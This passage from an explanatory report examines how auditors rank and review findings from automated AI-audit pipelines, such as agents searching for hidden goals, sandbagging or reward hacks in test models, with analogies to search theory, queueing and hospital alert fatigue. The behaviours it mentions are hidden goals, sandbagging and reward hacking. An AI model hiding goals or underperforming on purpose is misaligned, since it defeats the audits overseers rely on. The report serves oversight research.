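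These success rates use a lenient standard, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right. If every run produced ten guesses and each successful run contained exactly one correct guess, a 50% success rate would mean that 5% of the guesses were correct. A reviewer would have to check 20 guesses on average to find each correct one.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools passed this test but did not help the agent much. They give three reasons:

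- The agent often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.
- It followed false leads, because some tools produced signs of misalignment where there was none, and feature lists contained many irrelevant entries.
- It sometimes saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an ordinary quirk.

A pipeline can therefore produce the right evidence and still rank it too low for anyone to see. An audit team has to test the whole pipeline, including the ranking, to measure how many problems would reach a reviewer.

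Repeating an investigation can help. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a single investigator agent found the hidden goal of a test model in 13% of runs, and that it tended to fixate on early ideas. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had an outer process combine their results, which raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, if runs succeed independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

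1 − 0.87ⁿ

Independent runs with a perfect selector would achieve 50% with five runs and 75% with ten. "Many" runs presumably means more than five, so the system fell short of this. Either the runs made the same mistakes or the outer process sometimes failed to select the right answer.

These numbers come from an older agent that Anthropic had developed on the same test model. Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it left many potentially concerning transcripts for people to read, so more automated searching increased the amount of human review.

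### AI checkers that repeat other systems' mistakes

Another AI system could check the findings before humans do. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested an AI checker on a simulated supply chain rather than on interpretability findings. Six agents each handled one step and filed a report, and an AI auditor then judged whether something had gone wrong and where. Arslan had inserted the faults, so the right answers were known.

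The auditor rejected some false alarms, but its verdict depended heavily on whether another system had already made an accusation. It made no allegations in the 7,996 episodes with no fault and no alarm from any agent. When there was no fault but an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time if the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, and 62.6% of the time if they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

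The effect was strongest when there was a real fault and every agent that named a source named the wrong one. With GPT-4.1 Mini agents, the auditor found the true source in 4.1% of these episodes when it read the agents' reports, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five possible sources. Given the raw documents for the same episodes, it found the true source 60.3% of the time.

Arslan then deleted one clause from each report, the one naming the suspected source, and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy in these episodes rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. But when an agent had named the right source, deleting the clause reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. If w is the share of wrong suggestions, then in percentage points:

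change in accuracy = 41.2w − 14.7(1 − w)

Hiding a label from the checker helps overall when more than about 26% of labels are wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected 38% of labels by hand, which would favour hiding them, but the 26% threshold comes from a supply-chain simulation and may not carry over to interpretability. Stronger auditors were also misled by wrong conclusions. In episodes where the conclusion was wrong, GPT-5 was right 5.0% of the time when it saw the clause stating the conclusion and 28.1% of the time when it didn't. In a second simulation, about software delivery, hiding the conclusion helped even more when it was wrong and did no clear harm when it was right.

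An audit pipeline could store each finding's evidence separately from its label. The checker would receive the passages and measurements and write its own description before seeing the original label. People may need similar protection, since they too tend to accept a machine's judgement instead of checking for themselves.

### Combining several models

Different models catch different errors. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used five models to look for defects in tests of AI agents, such as instructions that contradict the official solution. Human experts had already reviewed 50 bioinformatics tasks and corrected 17 of them, and the researchers divided those corrections into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 (54.2%), while the five together identified 20 (83.3%).

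The five models together reported 383 suspected defects, including duplicates, compared with 66 from the best single model, so each of the seven additional issues came with about 45 more reports. Running all five models cost less than $15, so the main expense is reading the reports. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to go through 272 reports that did not match the experts' corrections, or about 13 seconds each. A quick first look may be enough when each report cites specific lines of code, but few interpretability findings are that easy to check.

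Some unmatched reports were correct. For example, the experts had not flagged that one official solution removed two samples that the instructions never mentioned, but all five models noticed it. Agreement between models was useful here, but its value depends on the models not sharing the same weakness. Suppose each of five models wrongly accepts 20% of false findings. All five will accept the same false finding 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they all make the same errors.

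Shared errors are a realistic concern in interpretability. Delphi mislabelled features that are about output, and so did Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which ran on the same model. In Haklay and colleagues' test, the agent and the judge came from different companies, but both had been exposed to the published circuit. Using models from several companies is better than using one model five times, but it does not make their errors independent.

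An audit team also can't just sort findings by the models' own confidence. Tu and colleagues' software gave the heading "Confirmed" to any report in which the model put its confidence at 80% or more, even though no person or experiment had confirmed the finding yet. Tu and colleagues warn that neither these numbers nor the severity ratings are calibrated. Confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence turn out to be true.

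### Running a test instead of judging the claim

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, checked suspected defects by running code. Their system is mainly a tool for writing programs that grade AI agents' work, but they also audited existing graders, including those for 82 tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. An AI auditor read the code and reported 723 suspected defects. The list then went through several checks:

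| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| The AI auditor reported a defect | 723 |
| The cited code existed and matched the report | 715 |
| A second AI system failed to refute the report | 158 |
| The researchers ran a counterexample | 70 |
| The counterexample confirmed the defect | 36 |

For each counterexample, the system built a solution that should expose the defect and predicted its score. One grader, for instance, gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". Of the 70 counterexamples, 36 confirmed the defect, 2 refuted it, 1 failed to run and 31 were inconclusive because the official solution did not get full marks on the researchers' computers. The defect was therefore confirmed in 95% of the 38 conclusive results. If the other 34 cases were all false reports, the figure would be 51%.

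The auditor rarely made things up. Of the findings the refuter discarded, 83% described intended behaviour or exaggerated a problem's severity, and only 4% relied on misread code or invented numbers. Interpretability pipelines may have a similar problem, since a feature can be real and accurately labelled but unimportant. Checking that the evidence exists would not remove such findings.

The refuter cut the workload by nearly 80%, but we don't know how many real defects it discarded. It was instructed to treat any doubt as a refutation, and the researchers ran counterexamples only for reports that survived. An audit team that uses a refuter should test a random sample of the findings the refuter rejects. Zhang and colleagues tested the auditor on one correct grader and one with a planted defect. It got both right, but two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

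AI judges can also be inconsistent. In another benchmark, a language model graded answers to 500 tasks. When researchers submitted identical answers twice, with randomness set to the minimum, the model changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct answers that the researchers had reworded.

Automatically written tests also have errors. On one set of 33 tasks, the graders that Veritas wrote accepted only 45% of the official solutions. If an agent wrote equally strict causal tests for interpretability findings, more than half of the real findings would fail. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the test's design, particularly when the finding would be serious if true.

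Software security uses the same principle when a researcher proves a flaw by exploiting it. The equivalent for an interpretability finding is a causal test with a prediction made in advance. This is harder than testing a grader, because there may be no official solution to compare with and a strong intervention can damage the model. In Tan and colleagues' real-estate task, one feature made the model write more about property but raised the share of garbled outputs from 32.5% to 52.5%. The test therefore needs a separate measure of whether the output still makes sense, in addition to the usual random comparison.

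### Which signals can rank findings

A signal is useful for ranking if it appears much more often in real findings than in false ones. In the notation of the earlier precision formula, passing a test multiplies the odds that a finding is real by r/f, the recall divided by the false-flag rate. The table applies this to findings with a base rate of 1%. The rates are invented to illustrate the differences.

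| Signal | Real findings that pass | False findings that pass | Chance that a passing finding is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent label | 95% | 85% | 1.1% |
| Causal test | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| Two causal tests with independent errors | 49% | 0.25% | 66% |
| Two causal tests with identical errors | 70% | 5% | 12% |

Causal tests deserve the most weight, provided they include a random comparison and use prompts not used to produce the finding. Next is independent replication, which means repeating the experiment with new prompts, a different autoencoder or a different method, preferably by a system that has not seen the first conclusion. A second model's agreement after reading the first model's report does not count as replication.

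Detection and fuzzing scores should carry less weight. They can help remove labels that do no better than a label borrowed from another feature, but small score differences should not decide what a person reads. A low score should not exclude a finding either, since careful expert labels can score badly and features related to output are especially hard to describe.

Fluent wording and a model's stated confidence should carry almost no weight until the audit team has compared them with confirmed results. Agreement between models should count for more if they worked from the raw evidence and have different known weaknesses. None of these signals measures how much harm a mechanism could do, so the team has to account for that separately when it ranks findings.

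## How should a fixed number of review hours be divided?

An audit team that can estimate how likely a finding is to be real, and how much harm it could do, can combine the estimates into a score:

score = p × h × d / t

Here p is the chance that the finding is real, h is the harm prevented if a reviewer confirms it, d is the chance that a reviewer will confirm it if it is real, and t is the review time in hours. The score estimates the harm prevented per hour of review, so the team reviews the highest-scoring findings first. The table uses invented values, with harm in arbitrary units.

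| Finding | p | h | d | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of a grader | 30% | 20 | 80% | 2 | 2.4 |
| Possible sandbagging | 10% | 100 | 60% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Possible hidden goal | 2% | 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Formatting quirk | 95% | 0.1 | 95% | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The score takes the stakes into account, unlike a ranking by probability alone, but it depends on the team's guess about the harm. If the hidden goal would do 3,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, it moves from third place to first. Errors also multiply, so if p, h and d are each wrong by a factor of two, the score can be wrong by a factor of eight. Sorting findings into a few broad bands therefore reflects the uncertainty more accurately than treating 1.5 as clearly better than 1.0.

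The rule comes from search theory. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a target hidden in one of several boxes. Each box takes time to search, and a search can miss the target. To minimize the average time to find the target, the searcher should always open the box with the highest value of (chance that it holds the target) × (chance of noticing the target if it is there) / (search time). When searches never miss, this matches a 1956 rule for scheduling jobs.

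*Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026), a paper about robots that look for objects in houses, contains a short proof that items with the highest chance of success per hour should go first. The proof relies on swapping neighbouring items on the list. For example, item A might have a 20% chance of success and take 4 hours, while item B has a 10% chance and takes 1 hour. If the search ends at the first success, starting with A takes 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 hours on average, and starting with B takes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 hours, so B, which has the higher chance per hour, should go first. The same rule holds for any neighbouring pair, so repeated swaps sort the whole list.

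The rule also covers second opinions. If a review fails to confirm a finding, the chance that it is real falls from p to:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For the grader finding, this is a drop from 30% to about 8%, which lowers the score from 2.4 to 0.63. That is still higher than the formatting quirk's score, so a second reviewer should check the grader finding before anyone reviews the quirk. This assumes the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's.

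### When the greedy rule works

In an audit, the team wants to confirm as much as possible before a deadline, rather than find one target. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different weights and values to get the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Here an item's weight is the hours it takes to review, and the limit is the total hours available.

Choosing findings in order of score is a greedy method, because each pick is the best one available at the time and is never revised. It would be optimal if reviewers could do part of a review and get the same part of its value. Because they can't, the greedy list may leave some hours unused, but it falls short of the best possible list by less than the value of the first finding that did not fit. With 160 hours and no review longer than 2 hours, the list has at least 79 findings, and the shortfall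 is less than the value of that one excluded finding.

Greedily choosing reviews by expected value per hour can fail badly when one review needs most of the available hours. Suppose a team has 40 hours and two candidates. A 2-hour review has an expected value of 3 units, or 1.5 per hour, and a 40-hour circuit investigation has an expected value of 40, or 1 per hour. The greedy method picks the short review, which leaves too few hours for the investigation, so the team gets an expected 3 units instead of 40.

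A simple correction is to compare the greedy list with the first finding that did not fit and choose whichever is worth more. This guarantees at least half of the best possible value, as long as each finding fits the budget by itself. Another correction is to split a large investigation into stages, so that the team can stop after a few hours if the early results are poor.

### A quick first look before a full review

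Staging helps with short reviews too. Suppose a pipeline reports 200 findings, of which 20 are real. A full review takes 2 hours, and the team has 160 hours. If the team cannot rank the findings, it can fully review 80 of them and will catch 8 real ones on average.

The team could first give each finding a 15-minute look that passes 90% of real findings and 20% of false ones. Looking at all 200 takes 50 hours and leaves 18 real findings and 36 false ones, and reviewing these 54 in full takes another 108 hours. The team catches 18 real findings in 158 hours, more than twice as many as before. The earlier total and this one both assume that reviewers are always right in a full review. If they recognised only 80% of real findings, the totals would fall to 6.4 and 14.4, but the ratio would stay the same.

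The advantage depends on how many false findings the first look lets through. If more findings pass than the team can review, some will go unread. The table assumes that 90% of real findings pass. In the last column, the team stops taking first looks while it still has time to review everything that has passed.

| False findings passed | Sent on from all 200 | Real ones caught after looking at all 200 | Real ones caught if the team stops in time |
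|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| 20% | 54 | 18 | 18 |
| 40% | 90 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| 59% | 124 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 76% | 155 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 180 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

A team that insists on looking at everything loses its advantage when about 59% of false findings pass, and one that stops in time loses it at about 76%. Setting the two plans' catches per hour equal gives a general condition for the team that stops in time. A first look pays if:

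(share of real findings passed) − (share of false findings passed) > (first-look time) / (full-review time × share of findings that are false)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25 / (2 × 0.9), or about 14 percentage points. Even a fairly crude first look has a larger gap than that. A slow one may not have a large enough gap, because if it took an hour, the gap would have to exceed 56 points. At that speed, the original first look, with its gap of 70 points, would catch only about 9 real findings.

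These totals count all real findings equally. The two that reviewers reject at the first look could be the most serious, particularly if serious mechanisms are harder to recognise in 15 minutes. A team can allow for this by sending findings with a very high h straight to full review.

### Reviewing only what could change the decision

A review is useful to an audit if its result could lead someone to act differently. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of a review its value of information and calculate it by comparing the best decision without the review to the best decision with it.

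Suppose that releasing a model with a certain flaw would cost 100 units and that retraining the model to remove the flaw would cost 20. If the finding has a 10% chance of being real, release costs 10 units on average, so the team would release the model without a review. A perfect review would lead it to retrain only in the 10% of cases where the flaw is real, at an average cost of 2. The review is therefore worth 8 units. In general:

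value of a perfect review = (the smaller of 100p and 20) − 20p

This gives 0.8 units when p is 1%, 8 at 10%, 16 at 20%, 10 at 50% and 1 at 95%. Review is most valuable at 20%, where the team is undecided between release and retraining. At 95%, the team should retrain without a review, since a review would almost certainly lead to the same decision.

The basic score gives a different answer because it always rises with p. It is correct when the team will release the model unless a review confirms a problem, in which case h is 100 − 20 = 80 units. It overrates findings that the team would act on without a review, unless the team needs the review to learn how to fix the flaw or outsiders will not accept the finding without one.

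By the same reasoning, reviewers can skip findings that nobody would act on, such as formatting quirks. Once a confirmed flaw forces the developer to retrain, findings that retraining would probably remove can also wait for the new version.

Social media platforms have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly send people the borderline posts and let software decide the rest. Lykouris and Weng show that this is a good rule if the software's estimates are equally uncertain for every type of post. If they aren't, a post that looks safe but belongs to an unpredictable type can deserve review more than a borderline post of a predictable type. An auditor could apply this to features whose automated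 labels are often wrong, because a harmless label on such a feature is weak evidence that the feature is harmless.

### Near-duplicates

The basic score treats each finding as separate, but a pipeline may report one mechanism many times. Suppose 50 findings describe the same reward hack and score 2 each, while 10 unrelated findings score 1 each. If every review takes 2 hours, a team with 100 hours will review all 50 duplicates and nothing else. Reviewing one duplicate and all 10 unrelated findings would take 22 hours.

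Clustering, as in Anthropic's audits, solves this if a reviewer reads one representative of each group. Further reviews within a group have diminishing returns. If the mechanism is real and each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of recognising it, the chance that at least one of k reviewers does so is:

1 − 0.4ᵏ

This is 60% for one review, 84% for two and 94% for three. The second review adds 24 percentage points and the third adds only 10, so the team should lower the scores of the remaining members after each review and sort the list again. The robot in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* has to do the same, because a single view can show several possible hiding places. When returns diminish like this, the greedy rule is no longer exactly optimal, but if all reviews take equally long, re-sorting after each one still achieves at least 63% of the best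 possible value.

Clustering can still hide a serious finding among harmless ones. If 1 finding in a group of 50 is serious, a reviewer who reads one at random has a 2% chance of seeing it, and reading five raises the chance to only 10%. A better second choice is the finding least similar to the first. Reading it takes one more review and tests whether the findings in the group all describe a single mechanism.

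### Uncertain probabilities

A team usually estimates p from earlier reviews, and the ranking decides which findings get reviewed, so an early mistake can become permanent. Suppose reviewers have checked 40 findings about deception and confirmed 8, and have checked 3 about sabotage and confirmed none. If 20% of sabotage findings were real, three reviews would still confirm none about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). But a team that estimated p directly from these results would set it to 0% for sabotage and never review another sabotage finding.

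Statisticians call this a bandit problem. A gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. A common solution is to rank each option by the top of its plausible range instead of its average. With 95% confidence, the true confirmation rate is below about 33% for the deception findings and below 63% for the sabotage findings, so the team reviews a sabotage finding next. If five more sabotage reviews confirm nothing, the upper limit for sabotage drops to 31% and the team returns to the deception findings.

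Lykouris and Weng found that this method alone explores too little when reviews also train the software that handles everything else, because it ignores the information a review provides about future cases. Their algorithm adds a separate queue for posts worth reviewing mainly for that information. These posts get priority, but the queue holds only one at a time, so they don't use up the reviewers' capacity.

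The US tax agency separates exploration from ordinary audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the agency uses a research sample of returns both to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a risk model, which then selects the other audits. From 2006 to 2011, the sample contained about 12,800 to 14,700 returns a year, and more than half of these audits did not change the tax owed. They were an inefficient way to collect money, but the agency needs them to train the model. It does not retrain the model on the audits the model selected.

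If an interpretability team with 160 hours reserved 10% for exploration, it could do 8 full reviews or 64 first looks in that time. These are best done early in the audit, while the results can still change the ranking. Random checks also help estimate what the audit missed.

Random order also helps if someone could otherwise predict the order of review. In the games that Lidbetter analyses, an opponent chooses where to hide the target. If there are ten boxes that each take an hour to search, an opponent who knows the order will use the last box, and the search will take ten hours. If the searcher opens the boxes in random order, the search takes 5.5 hours on average wherever the target is. An outside auditor could face this problem if a developer knew which categories of finding the auditor always reads last.

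### When findings arrive faster than people review them

So far the findings have been a fixed list, but a pipeline that monitors a model throughout training keeps producing more. If 50 findings arrive each day and reviewers finish 40, the backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches 300 after a month. It will keep growing whatever order reviewers work in, and one finding in five will never get a review.

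Queues can become long even when reviewers are fast enough on average, because arrivals come in bursts and some reviews take longer than expected. In the simplest model, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times, the average number of findings waiting or under review is:

u / (1 − u)

The average backlog is 4 findings when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A team that plans to use every available hour should therefore expect long delays.

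*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) gives a formula for the number of reviewers needed behind an AI filter. For each type of case, the formula multiplies the number arriving by the share that passes the filter, then divides by the number one reviewer can handle in the same period. The total across all types is the number of reviewers needed. Suppose 1,000 findings arrive each day, 10% of them real, and a filter passes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 90 real and 180 false findings a day, or 270 in total. If each reviewer completes four 2-hour reviews a day, the team needs 67.5 full-time reviewers. That only matches the average load, and the team would need more people to keep delays short.

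When delay itself does harm, the usual priority rule divides the harm from each day of waiting by the hours the review takes. Suppose delaying one finding does 6 units of harm a day and reviewing it takes 3 hours, while delaying another does 3 units a day and reviewing it takes 1 hour. The first scores 6 ÷ 3 = 2 and the second 3 ÷ 1 = 3, so the second goes first. This is the earlier ranking rule with the daily harm from delay in place of the expected harm averted.

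The harm from delay is hard to know in advance. A harmful post does damage in proportion to how many people see it before a moderator removes it, and nobody can be sure how popular it will become. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) adapts the priority rule to this case. In an audit, the harm from delay depends on when the finding appears. During training, delay may let the model keep learning a bad habit. In a one-time audit before release, waiting does little harm until the deadline, when any benefit from the unread findings is lost, so the knapsack version fits better.

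A team that can't keep up with its findings also has to decide which ones to leave out of the queue. Lykouris and Weng compare the expected loss from leaving a post to the software with the delay that human review of it would cause for other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. As the queue grows, a post therefore needs a higher expected loss to be admitted. They prove that relying only on software or only on people makes the excess loss grow at least in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. Under their rule, the upper bound on this loss grows only with the square root of that time.

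### Controlling the share of false findings

Another way to shorten a long list of findings is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings among those a procedure selects. A pipeline that runs thousands of tests will get some strong results by chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. If 10,000 features have no effect and the pipeline accepts every p-value below 0.05, it will report about 500 of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen target.

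The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its own limit:

limit = (rank / number of tests) × target

It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that finding and everything ranked above it. With 10 tests and a target of 10%, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank | P-value | Limit | Within limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
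| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.05 | No | No |

If the other five p-values are also over their limits, the procedure accepts four findings. It accepts the third, even though that p-value is over its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit. On average across many such lists, at most 10% of the accepted findings will be false if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

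Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't account for how much harm each finding could involve. The procedure applies the same limits to a formatting quirk and a hidden goal, so it may accept the quirk and drop the hidden goal because the evidence for the goal is slightly weaker. It also doesn't limit how many real findings the team misses. A team can tolerate many false leads about a catastrophic risk if they take little time to check, so the false discovery rate is better suited to cleaning up a long list of minor findings than to deciding which serious ones to read.

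Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a related method to features of Pythia-70M, a very small model, to find those that help predict whether a film review is positive. The method pairs each feature with a synthetic "knockoff", which varies with the other features in the same way but has no connection to whether the review is positive. A feature is selected if it is sufficiently more useful than its knockoff for the prediction. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 features.

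Failing such a test does not show that a feature is irrelevant, so it does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or misleading correlations. The guarantee also depends on modelling the features with a bell-shaped distribution, which fits poorly when a feature is usually zero. The method tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so it left out rarely active ones, which could include those that matter most in an audit.

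Passing a statistical test also doesn't mean that a feature affects behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of a model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A pipeline that used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure had selected 39 features for this kind of task. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. The researchers picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but their wider results agree. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, when switching off a feature had an effect, predictions based on statistical association got its direction right in only 17–35% of cases.

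A gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small internal change, gave the correct direction in 91–97% of cases. It takes one extra calculation per prompt, so a pipeline could run it on every candidate before a person reviews it.

### Why many findings have no valid p-value

Many interpretability findings can't go through the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure because they have no p-values. An automated label or a cluster of transcripts is a description, and calculating a p-value for it would require knowing what the pipeline would produce if there were nothing to find, which nobody has specified.

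Choosing the comparison is difficult as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity related to emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper proposes running an interpretability method on networks with random weights to see how often it produces an equally good result:

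p-value = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

In one experiment, simple classifiers used the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised versions of the model.

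The test can require many random networks when the list of findings is long. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If a pipeline tests 10,000 findings with a target of 10%, the limit for the top-ranked finding is 0.00001. The team could then accept no findings unless at least 991 reached the smallest possible p-value. To accept a single finding on its own, the team would need 99,999 random networks.

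Searching and testing on the same data also invalidates p-values. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers often check results as they come in, look for failures and report the best of many components, while ordinary p-values assume a single planned test. For example, someone who tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result has a false positive rate of about 14%.

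Asiaee adapts statistical methods that remain valid however often someone checks the results. In one case, Asiaee tested whether a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 restores at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The best method needed 102 trials to establish this with 95% confidence, while a simpler one needed 1,875. Such trials use computer time, so a pipeline can finish them before a person starts reading.

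These methods estimate the result of a specified experiment, but someone still has to choose the right experiment. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a simplified version by swapping internal values between two images. The two versions agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are sound, so a reviewer has to judge which one applies to the claim in the audit report.

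### The assumption about reviewers

All these calculations treat d, the chance that a reviewer recognises a real finding, as fixed. Lidbetter's rule assumes that each search's outcome is independent of earlier searches, and Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always sees whether a post is harmful. Neither assumption allows for reviewers becoming tired, bored or used to false alarms.

The person taking first looks in the two-stage example reads 180 false findings and 20 real ones. If reading so many false findings led them to pass 45% of the real ones instead of 90%, the team would catch 9 instead of 18, barely more than the 8 it would catch with no first look. The plan works only if reviewers stay just as accurate when the queue is long and mostly false.

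## What do hospital alerts show about reviewers who receive too many warnings?

Hospital software sends clinicians many warnings, most of which need no action, and records how they respond. These records are some of the best evidence on whether skilled people stay attentive when most of the leads they receive are false.

These hospital warnings are called clinical decision support alerts. When a clinician enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and a database of known risks, such as allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. If it finds a match, it displays a warning, often in a window that blocks work until the clinician responds. Clinicians accept the alert if they cancel or change the order, and override it if they go ahead anyway. Other alerts are reminders, for example that a patient is due for a vaccine.

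Alert fatigue is declining attention to warnings among people who receive many that need no action. Researchers often take a high override rate as a sign of it, although a clinician can also override an alert after reading it carefully and finding it wrong.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Articles often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers.

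The two ends of the range appear to come from different studies in Boston. At a teaching hospital, the override rate for alerts about definite allergies rose from 49% to 73% over five years. In primary care, doctors overrode 96% of alerts about drug interactions of medium severity. The range also leaves out some lower figures in the same review, such as 27% for alerts about serious overdoses.

Many recent override rates are near the top of the range or above it. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that clinicians at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a rate of 95% for 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where each inpatient prescription triggered more than three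 alerts on average. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a rate of 92% for interaction alerts.

Clinicians don't treat all alerts this way. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning that appears when a genetic test suggests a patient will break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts, and the rate was about the same in 2024 as in 2020. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. This suggests that an alert can still get clinicians' attention when it gives them new information about a patient.

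### Too many alerts or too many repeats?

One explanation of alert fatigue is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort. The other is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a warning they have seen many times. The remedy for overload is fewer alerts or simpler work, and the remedy for habituation is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

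Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue, overload and habituation, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used records of about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. If overload were the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of alerts. If habituation were the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall.

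The number of patients or visits made no clear difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders, but acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but less certain, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

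Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts as evidence of overload, reasoning that they are usually uninformative and still take effort to dismiss. But habituation would also predict that acceptance falls as the share of repeats rises. Part of the fall could come from the changing mix of reminders, even if clinicians' attention stayed the same. Suppose clinicians accept a fixed share of new reminders and no repeats. If repeats rise from 25% to 30% of the total, new reminders fall from 75% to 70%, and overall acceptance falls by about 7%. The clinicians did accept some repeats, so the real effect would be smaller.

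The direct test of habituation was weak. Only six new reminders had enough data, from 46 clinicians, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one reminder. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, which patients seen later in the season had probably already received elsewhere. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have learned to dismiss pop-ups in general before the six new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation.

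Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied how 1,152 doctors in Singapore responded to a reminder to consider removing a patient's urinary catheter, starting from the alert's first day. The alert appeared 66,049 times in 20 months. Doctors dismissed it 91% of the time, and in 72.5% of all cases they did so in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

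To measure habit, the researchers gave each doctor a score H that starts at zero and changes after every alert:

new H = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.65, and one acknowledgement then lowers it only to 0.59. When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. Interns and senior specialists had similar response times.

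This supports habituation better than the earlier test did, but doctors who dismiss an alert quickly aren't necessarily being careless. The catheter alert returned every time a doctor opened the record, until someone gave a reason for keeping the catheter or ordered its removal. A doctor saw it about eight times per patient on average, and recognising a message read earlier that day takes less than three seconds. The study did not compare dismissals with what the patients needed.

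Volume and repetition may well both contribute to alert fatigue, but most hospital data can't separate their effects because systems that send many alerts also send many repeats. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described both feeling overloaded and dismissing alerts automatically. One said staff felt no fatigue because the alerts were so unhelpful that they didn't rely on them.

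### When overriding an alert is correct

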